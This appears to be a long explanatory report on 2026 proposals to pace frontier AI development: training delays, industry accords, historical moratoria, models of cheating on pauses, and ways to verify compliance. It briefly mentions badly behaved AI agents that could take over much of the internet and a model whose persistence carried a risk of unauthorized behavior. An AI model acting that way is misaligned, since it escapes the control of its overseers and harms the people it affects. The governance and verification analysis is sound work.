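The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each new model immediately speeds up work on its successor, people have less and less time to study each one before the next arrives. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a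 qualified agency could extend.

For now the rule is an experiment, and Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier" and which research counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from other research because, for example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also a better research assistant. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model.

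### From a petition to a White House accord

The AI company employees who signed the July statement had argued that no company could slow down alone. At a staff meeting in early September, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause that would include rival companies, Siddiqui reported.

On September 12, Amodei publicly argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two would be useful now because researchers can learn much from current models about controlling dangerous ones, whereas a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models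 were too weak for that.

He proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

Amodei's rivals replied within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the replies that Berkowitz quotes commits a company to a date or a limit, so they were easy to make. They still mark a change from 2023, when no leading developer endorsed the call for a pause.

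Anthropic adopted the first of the three steps immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Under it, evaluators are supposed to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI later made the same commitment, but that neither company has granted fully employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. METR, for instance, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, but before the report came out, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

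On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not hack into systems.
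- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

A company could satisfy all four layers of the accord without pausing or slowing its training. When an evaluator finds a problem, the company must make sure it is corrected, but the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not require the company to stop training in the meantime. The accord carries no legal penalties, names no common auditor and sets no standard test. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’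 accord*.

OpenAI had proposed something stricter the day before in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Under such a rule, which has no equivalent in the accord, a company without the documents would have to stop the run.

On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement, and would block the training or deployment of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching safeguards. In a separate essay the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). They wrote that OpenAI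 would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other leading developers to promise the same. Their proposal did not include a numerical limit or a timetable, or say who would enforce it.

### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Anthropic can lawfully postpone a training run by six weeks on its own, but if it signed an agreement with OpenAI and Google to do the same, customers or the government might sue all three for acting as a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, which is why he asked for a waiver.

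Companies run less risk by agreeing on safety standards than by agreeing on dates, and the accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on such standards. A standard that took months to satisfy could slow all of them without any agreement on dates. But companies that write their own standard have little reason to make it that demanding, and if they did, a rival outside the group could accuse them of using safety to restrict competition.

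The legal obstacle to slowing down together explains only part of the companies' behavior. The law did not prevent any company from slowing down alone, but only OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had stopped or postponed training.

### Did pacing change anything visible?

Companies kept releasing frontier models after Amodei's September essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in late September. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October and released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, by which time it had released four Gemini 4 models, according to Freedom Bunker.

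This list shows no sign of a slowdown, but it is a poor test of what the companies did after September 12 because pretraining takes months. A model released ten days after Amodei published his essay must have been nearly finished by then. For the same reason, Anthropic's delay can't leave a gap in its releases before 2027.

The most visible change came on September 28, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported delay applied to Astra, so GPT-6.1 Sol still came out that week. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited Astra as an example of the company's pacing.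 Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, but it announced this three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, so customers have had little time to notice.

Any slowdown also has to be measured against accelerating progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. A company working at double speed that lost six full weeks in a year would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. Anthropic is losing less than six full weeks of work, because only pretraining has stopped.

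METR's estimate shows why a delay of a given number of weeks accomplishes less now than it would have in 2023. It isn't evidence that pacing failed, because METR finished its work before the announced delay could have had much effect.

### Accusations about motives

On the night of Amodei's September essay, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop." Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic's delay partly meets his challenge, since no law required it and no rival had to match it. OpenAI's September stop is weaker evidence because an incident forced the company to stop.

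Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, made the accusation again in November. He argued that large companies can afford "armies of lawyers" and so would end up writing the rules. He also objected that Amodei had not explained who would control the regulators. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would spare a company like Argil. But it would burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, because testing and waiting periods would take the newcomer about as much money and time as they would take Anthropic. A ban on using new models for research, however, would burden the leading companies most, because they would lose the use of the best models.

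Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics better evidence. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state AI rules. Within days, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise that part. By November 30, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Public criticism may have changed the company's position, but the draft shows that it had recently been asking Congress for much less than its chief executive now recommends.

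The other accusation concerns Anthropic's stock, which had begun trading eleven days before the November essay. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay appeared, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much the essay contributed. The prospectus had listed the delay among the risks to investors, which would be unusual if the company were using the delay to promote the stock. Anthropic may have chosen a favorable moment to publicize the decision, but it made the decision before the shares went on sale.

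This accusation fits OpenAI less well. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

### The American and Chinese governments

President Trump rejected a slowdown in the week of OpenAI's September stop, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. Three days after Condon reported this, Trump signed the accord, which did not require a slowdown. He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Some legislators want to go much further, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a mandatory pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal.

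Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed that same week to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate safety efforts. Amodei welcomed a White House plan for a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. These steps could help contain an accident, but they do not limit how fast either country's developers work. Berkowitz said nobody in China was having a similar debate about stopping.

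China is also the main reason Amodei gives for limiting how much American companies slow down. He estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, six weeks of lost progress would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of that lead. Amodei's plan therefore allows for delays of months at most unless China also slows down. He favors keeping export controls on advanced chips, which could lengthen the lead and leave more time for safety work.

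Thezvi thinks that the United States has a larger advantage over China than Amodei suggests, and that it has other ways to restrain China. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would get ahead would not apply to such a pause, but his other objections would, because he believes that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

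## Conditions under which restraint has held

The AI training pauses of 2026 are the latest in a series of halts and requests for restraint that began with the fission papers of 1939. The table compares the main ones. Its entries for cost and chance of detection are rough judgments based on each case's history, since nobody has measured either. The table omits mirror bacteria because nobody can make them yet.

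| Case | Capable parties | Cost of waiting | Scope | End date | Gatekeeper | Chance of detection | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | A few laboratories | Credit, funding | Publishing neutron results | None | One willing journal | Near certain | None | Collapsed within weeks |
| Fission papers, 1940–45 | American physicists | Delayed credit | Publishing on fission | None | American journals | Near certain | Paper not printed | Held through the war |
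| Cryptography review, 1980s | A few dozen researchers | Low | Papers that authors chose to submit | Two-year trial, then open-ended | None | Low | None | Many submitted; unknown number did not |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Unknown | Seven months | Two types of experiment | Meeting in February 1975 | None at first | Low | Reputation | No known breach |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three, plus France outside | Weapons development | Explosions; smallest yields undefined | Shifting | None | High for large tests | Rivals resume | Held almost three years |
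| Nuclear tests since the 1990s | Three largest powers | Low for the United States | Explosions | None | None | High above a kiloton | Rivals resume | No confirmed breach; accusations |
| Bird-flu experiments, 2012–13 | A few groups | One year | One type of experiment | 60 days, extended | None | Moderate | Reputation | No known breach |
| US virus funding pause, 2014–17 | Funded laboratories | Three years | Three groups of viruses | New policy | Federal funders | High | Loss of grant | No known breach |
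| Gene-edited pregnancies, 2015–18 | Many clinics | Chance to be first | Pregnancy only | None | Ethics committee | Low | Unclear | Broken |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI and several others | Low | Full model | None at first | Google's computers, unused | Near certain | None | OpenAI waited; students published a copy |
| Police face recognition, 2020 | Many companies; three pledged | Some sales | Differed by company | One year for Amazon, then open | None | Low | Reputation | Hard to verify |
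| Six-month AI pause, 2023 | A few leading developers | High | Training above GPT-4 | Six months | None | Low | None | No leading developer announced a pause |
| GPT-5.6 request, 2026 | OpenAI | 13 days | Public release | Government approval | None in law | Near certain | Implied threat of an order | OpenAI complied |
| OpenAI's stop, September 2026 | OpenAI | Eleven days or fewer | Its most capable models | New safeguards | None | Low | Reputation | Announced, not verified |
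| Anthropic's delay, 2026–27 | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Pretraining one model | January or later | None | Low | Reputation; penalties for misleading investors | Under way |

Famous cases are overrepresented here, so the share in which restraint held is not a success rate. People wrote about these cases because somebody made a public appeal, broke a promise or caused an alarm. A laboratory that quietly dropped a dangerous project or quietly broke its word would probably not appear.

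Matthijs Maas, who wrote the Verfassungsblog essay on restraint, has compiled a wider list of about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which he says need much more investigation. He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember failures of arms control and forget the weapons nobody built. For example, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. It is often unclear whether a government dropped a weapon because it was dangerous, because it cost too much or because officials fell out with one another.

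The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower rule. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up out of concern for harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also by AI Impacts, lists eleven such cases that the group has not investigated and three that it has: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Because the rule picks out only cases of restraint, readers can use the list to study how restraint works but not to estimate how often it fails.

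It is also unclear who was tempted in those three cases. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but no single country or company would have collected it. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so they are probably more tempted.

### What recurs, and what counts against it

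People who held back usually gave up little by waiting. The biologists of 1974 gave up two types of experiment for seven months, and OpenAI lost 13 days with GPT-5.6. The 2023 letter requested a six-month pause from companies in a commercial race, and none announced one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits the Asilomar rules with allowing decades of recombinant DNA research without a documented public health incident, so the biologists' pause did their field little lasting harm. He Jiankui is the main exception. Waiting would have harmed none of his patients, but he might have lost the chance to be first.

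Gatekeepers helped sustain two of the longer stops, the wartime censorship of fission papers and the virus funding pause. But the nuclear powers' testing moratoria have lasted about three decades without a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers can also fail. He Jiankui's team forged an ethics approval, and Google lent computers to both groups copying GPT-2 but did not ask for a say over publication. The journals of 1940 may also get too much credit for the restraint on fission papers. Smyth reports that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, and the number of papers sent for review fell almost to zero. Some of the credit may belong to Szilard's earlier appeal, even though it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2015 study by Grace, who found that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best but probably helped bring about the later censorship.

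A high chance of detection made no difference when nobody would punish a breach. Joliot-Curie and the Brown students published under their own names.

Having few parties helped less than one might expect. In 1939 a single French team defeated the plan to withhold fission results by publishing its own, which everyone could then read. France also stayed outside the nuclear test moratorium, but its tests gave the other powers no bomb designs, and the moratorium lasted another year and a half. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in the position of the French physicists, while one that secretly trains a model for its own use is more like a government testing a bomb.

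Both of the biologists' moratoria had end dates, but so did the 2023 letter. Fifteen cases are too few to statistically separate the effects of seven conditions that often occur together.

Social norms are hard to place in the table. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists long treated geoengineering as taboo. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Even a strong norm in a small field can depend on a few respected people.

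In his essay, Maas identifies several features that seem to have helped past restraint: slow development with uncertain benefits and no products to sell in the meantime, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds these features weak or absent in AI.

### When keeping a promise pays

A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a company has agreed to pause and is deciding whether to train a model in secret. G is what it would gain by cheating, L is what it would lose if caught, and p is the chance of being caught. V is what everyone's continued restraint is worth to the company. Cheating forfeits V, because the new model will sooner or later end the pause. The company keeps its word when

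p × L + V > G

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by cheating (G), lose $200 million if caught (L), and lose another $40 million whether or not it is caught (V). If the chance of being caught is 40 percent, the expected loss is $80 million plus V, or $120 million. That exceeds G, so the company complies. At 20 percent, the total is $80 million, so it cheats. The break-even chance is (G − V) / L, or 30 percent. If undetected cheating stayed hidden forever, the company would lose V only when caught, and the break-even chance would rise to about 42 percent.

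V becomes less secure as the number of parties grows. If restraint is worth something only when everyone keeps to it, and each of the other parties independently does so with 95 percent probability, then each one reduces V by 5 percent.

| Number of parties | Expected value of restraint | Chance of detection needed | Choice if the chance is 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $38 million | 31% | Comply |
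| 10 | $25 million | 37% | Comply |
| 20 | $15 million | 42% | Cheat |

With twenty parties the agreement can unravel, because the others can do the same sum and 95 percent soon looks too optimistic.

One experiment suggests that harsher penalties may do less to encourage restraint than reassuring each side that the other is holding back. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. Those two patterns come from analyses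 done only after the planned tests had found nothing, and the risk players faced was of an accident rather than of being caught.

The loss that deters a party can also come from the technology itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race toward superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. If both states consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the prize, each does better to pause whatever its rival does. If they fear it less, both may prefer a joint pause but worry about being the only one to stop, which was part of Joliot-Curie's difficulty in 1939. If they fear it less still and are nearly level, both race. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter. The model does not show whether either government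 fears a catastrophe enough to stop, and the researchers acknowledge that a lack of verification could still prevent a moratorium.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

In the simple model, the chance of being caught stays the same throughout the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why an AI agreement could become harder to police even if both sides comply.

In one scenario, two countries freeze their AI at its current level but continue safety research, and one is six months behind the other. The trailing country advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries, which at first account for 81 percent of its progress. As the gap closes, there is less left to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a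 pause by the United States alone might gain it only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause Gan describes. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every twelve because extra compute brings diminishing returns. A secret program therefore runs faster the later it starts, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started two years later. The leader would have to discover the cheating and restart its own program within that time.

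Gan scores each outcome to find out when cooperation breaks down. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A cheat who is caught in time also gets 1.0, because both countries then race. Successful cheating therefore scores 0.7 more than complying and 2.2 more than getting caught. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 percent.

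Inspectors are less likely to find a secret program when they have less time to look, so monitoring must become more intensive as the catch-up time shrinks. But neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because complying is worth only 1.5 more than racing. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 gives a 32 percent chance of detection only if inspectors have at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months. Adequate monitoring would still be possible after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

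Changing the assumptions moves the date a great deal:

| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8, where the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
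| Cheating by the leader also gets faster as compute grows | Month 12.4 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |

Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan also treats overtaking the frozen leader as decisive. Yet the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, even if it paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated. If only that goal mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. The scores also reflect less danger than the rest of Gan's scenario, in which full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of danger, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not dare restart development, so its threat to do so would not deter the follower.

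The shrinking response time is a more robust result than the date, because it appears in all of Gan's variants that give a country any time to respond. The response time shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop the decline.

### How an agreement should end

Finke graded seven ways of deciding when to relax limits on AI. The criteria were how well each tracks the real danger, how easily everyone can verify it, how much freedom it leaves to states, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. Progress in safety research and preparedness tracks the danger best but has little precedent. If the limits are relaxed only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose. Finke favors a fixed term followed by conditions about risk.

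The fixed term would last five years. During that time a new organization would propose conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. In extraordinary circumstances a state could leave with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long, so signatories would have time to react if an outsider started building one. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, partly because such clauses have caused disputes. The United Nations, for example, does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

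The plan resembles the recombinant DNA moratorium, in which biologists stopped first and set a date to write the rules. The bird-flu researchers resumed work a few weeks before their rules were final. Finke's extension is meant to prevent that. But five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection each year or schedule an earlier restart.

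### Does compliance require law?

Restraint has sometimes held without enforcement. Smyth calls the 1940 censorship purely voluntary and praises scientists' "complete cooperation." Two groups of biologists stopped work with no known breach, and the largest nuclear powers have apparently gone decades without a test, although the treaty banning tests is not in force. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) states without qualification that rules without enforcement are ignored, which is wrong if taken literally. It calls for legal and technical controls on chips, with inspections to check them.

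Law does not guarantee compliance either. By September 2025, according to Finke, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted emissions plans due that February. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated the treaty against biological weapons.

Contracts can sometimes restrict publication as a law would. Wallerstein reports that in December 1980 the National Science Foundation gave the cryptographer Leonard Adleman a grant on condition that he let the agency review any results that might need to be classified and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same terms for Ronald Rivest because it already sent all its cryptography results to the National Security Agency (NSA) voluntarily, and the two sides negotiated different wording. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and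 the First Amendment*, a law article, judged the NSA's voluntary review a failure and argued for legislation. That judgment seems too harsh, since the review was still running in 1996.

Wang and colleagues found that AI companies had kept their White House commitments unevenly. They recommended clearer definitions, commitments suited to each company's role, and ways for the public to verify compliance. None of this strictly requires a law, but the case for one is much stronger when companies would lose a lot by waiting. In the fifteen cases, no competing companies gave up a large advantage for long without being compelled to. Anthropic's delay comes closest, but it covers only one stage of work on one model and is planned to last six weeks or more. National laws would also leave out developers in other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial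 Superintelligence* estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

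## Signals that would show compliance by AI developers

A company that has promised to pause is more likely to keep its word if others would notice a breach. AI training has no equivalent of the seismic waves from a nuclear test, so outsiders have to piece together weaker signals. Outsiders can see the most when a model goes on sale and the least while the company is training it.

### What a missing release is worth

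Suppose a company announces a pause, and an observer gives even odds that it has actually paused. Ninety days pass without a new model. The observer estimates the probability of such a gap at 0.95 if the company has paused and 0.40 if it hasn't, because companies often go three months without releasing anything. (All these figures are invented.) The gap is therefore 2.375 times as likely under a pause (0.95 / 0.40). Multiplying the even odds by this ratio gives odds of 2.375 to 1, or a probability of about 70 percent that the company has paused.

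An independent inspector then reports that training has stopped. If such a report is ten times more likely under a pause than without one, the odds of a pause rise to 23.75 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. This multiplication works only if the inspector has evidence of their own, because a report inferred from the missing release would add no new information.

The result for the missing release depends heavily on the assumptions:

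| Change to the example | Probability of a pause after 90 days without a release | After the inspector's report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 96% |
| The observer starts at 10 percent instead of 50 | 21% | 73% |
| The company seldom releases models, so a gap has probability 0.80 without a pause | 54% | 92% |
| The company has finished models to release, so a gap has probability 0.45 under a pause | 53% | 92% |

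The last row is the realistic case for a short training pause. A company can keep releasing models it trained earlier, as OpenAI did in September 2026, so the pause may cause no gap in releases for months. The absence of releases is much better evidence that a company is keeping a pledge not to release anything, because a single release would break that pledge.

Model releases can also be delayed without any pledge or request, as Claude 3.5 Opus was in 2024. A model may perform worse than expected, chips or software may fail during training, or the company may lack the computing power to serve customers. Flerov could learn a lot from the absence of physics papers in 1942 because active fields rarely stop publishing. Gaps between AI releases are common, so an observer can learn less from them.

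Development can also stall while releases continue, so someone watching only release dates can miss the stall. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) describes it as common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before March 2026. During that time the company kept releasing better models by improving the later stages of training.

Even a confirmed release delay reveals little about training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer waits before release as pacing, because they don't slow the growth of capabilities inside the company.

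### Limited releases and internal use

During a limited release, outsiders can confirm only whether they themselves have access, while the company and its cloud provider have records of everyone using the model. The company may be excluding people for commercial reasons, such as the cost of running the model, and its official customer list may be incomplete. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorized group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, so the list did not include everyone who had the model, even if Anthropic intended to keep to it.

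Internal use is harder to see. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The public first heard of the model in April, so for about two months outsiders could not have known there was anything to withhold.

Unreleased models can also change estimates of how fast a company is moving. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. Including internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. A company could therefore appear to be slowing down because it was withholding more models.

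Outsiders would see almost no sign of Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research. The company publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, which rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent. The index would hardly change during the wait because researchers could keep using older versions of Claude. Checking the wait would require logs of which internal jobs used the new model and an independent reviewer to read them.

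### Power, chips and logs

A large training run uses a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The utility can measure the electricity, and thermal cameras may detect the heat from outside. But neither measurement shows what the chips are computing. If a company stops training and uses the same chips to serve customers, its power use may barely change. A drop in power use may also come from a repair or a fault rather than a pause in training.

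In theory, the pattern of power use over time could distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would probably be difficult if a government were trying to hide a training run. It is more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because they can then record the power patterns of known jobs.

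Chip counts measure how much a company could train, but not whether it is training. A company may buy chips throughout a pause without breaking its promise. Cloud contracts have the same weakness, because a customer may have to pay for rented chips it doesn't use. A cloud provider can see how many of its chips a customer is running and for how long, but it may not see what the customer runs on its own machines or with another provider.

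Logs of computation record the activity much more directly. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which a data center's operator logs the work its chips do, inspectors check the logs, and the operator then shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run.

Suppose a company has a data center with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Over 90 days, the company must account for 900,000 chip-days. Each training run is limited to 10²⁵ operations, a ceiling mentioned by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Reaching that limit would take these chips about 290,000 chip-days. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 850,000 chip-days, the remaining 50,000 are far too few for a violation. But ten such data centers would have 500,000 unexplained chip-days in total, enough for a forbidden run if the company could spread it across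 all ten.

Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. The ceiling on training compute would also have to be low, because a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of those models took less than that to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

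### What people and documents can reveal

Moving staff to safety work takes them away from other projects, and their former colleagues may notice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September 2026. The increase came from new hires as well as transfers, so it does not mean that work on capabilities shrank. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July, which gave OpenAI a reason to expand safety work whether or not it paused anything.

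Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of research effort. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. A company could move a hundred researchers to safety work while agents took over part of their previous work.

Whistleblowers can report things that no instrument would catch, such as a training run under a misleading name. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, and point to strong precedent. But the absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence of compliance. Dozens of people kept quiet about He Jiankui's experiment, and employees who own shares may lose money by exposing a breach. Interviews by inspectors should work better than waiting for volunteers, because an employee who wants to protect the company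 would have to lie rather than just stay quiet.

Embedded evaluators could combine interviews with access to logs. Amodei calls these evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts."

METR's autumn review of Anthropic came close to this. According to METR's summary, published in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had access to data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the division of computing power between them, as well as forecasts for future models. Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it could publish its overall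 conclusions about risk. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

METR's review did not verify Anthropic's delay, because it studied how much AI speeds up research and ended on October 29, before the original November date for pretraining. A future evaluator could probably report on a pause with fewer redactions, since it could state whether a run has started without revealing how the model works.

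Incident reports can expose a breach by accident. OpenAI's September disclosure concerned a model that was still in training. A similar report about an event during a claimed pause would be strong evidence of a breach. But companies make these reports after something goes wrong, so a careful secret program may never produce one. State rules on incident reporting may also change. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden them.

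Statements to investors are more credible than blog posts because a false one can bring legal liability. But Anthropic's prospectus gave no start date for the delayed pretraining. Companies also have reason to list anything that might hurt their business as a risk factor, so the prospectus may exaggerate how much safety measures will cost. The prospectus described only a decision, so investors will need later filings to learn whether Anthropic kept to it. OpenAI, which has no publicly traded shares, does not face the same disclosure rules.

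### Verification proposals and their readiness

Most proposals for checking AI agreements concern governments. Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China checking each other, when each can spend heavily on deception. A company's voluntary pledge should be easier to check, because a company has fewer ways to hide a data center from its own government. The list below gives the main proposals and how ready Scher and Thiergart estimated each to be in late 2024.

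| Mechanism | What it could establish | Readiness in late 2024 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay in place | Usable immediately | Companies or governments must let inspectors in; smuggled chips |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs more secure chips | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
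| Inspectors rerun a sample of declared jobs | The chips did the work in the register | Needs a data center that both sides trust | Such a data center is hard to create |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors must have physical access |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip is running the declared job | Less than two years to design and test one version | It must resist tampering |
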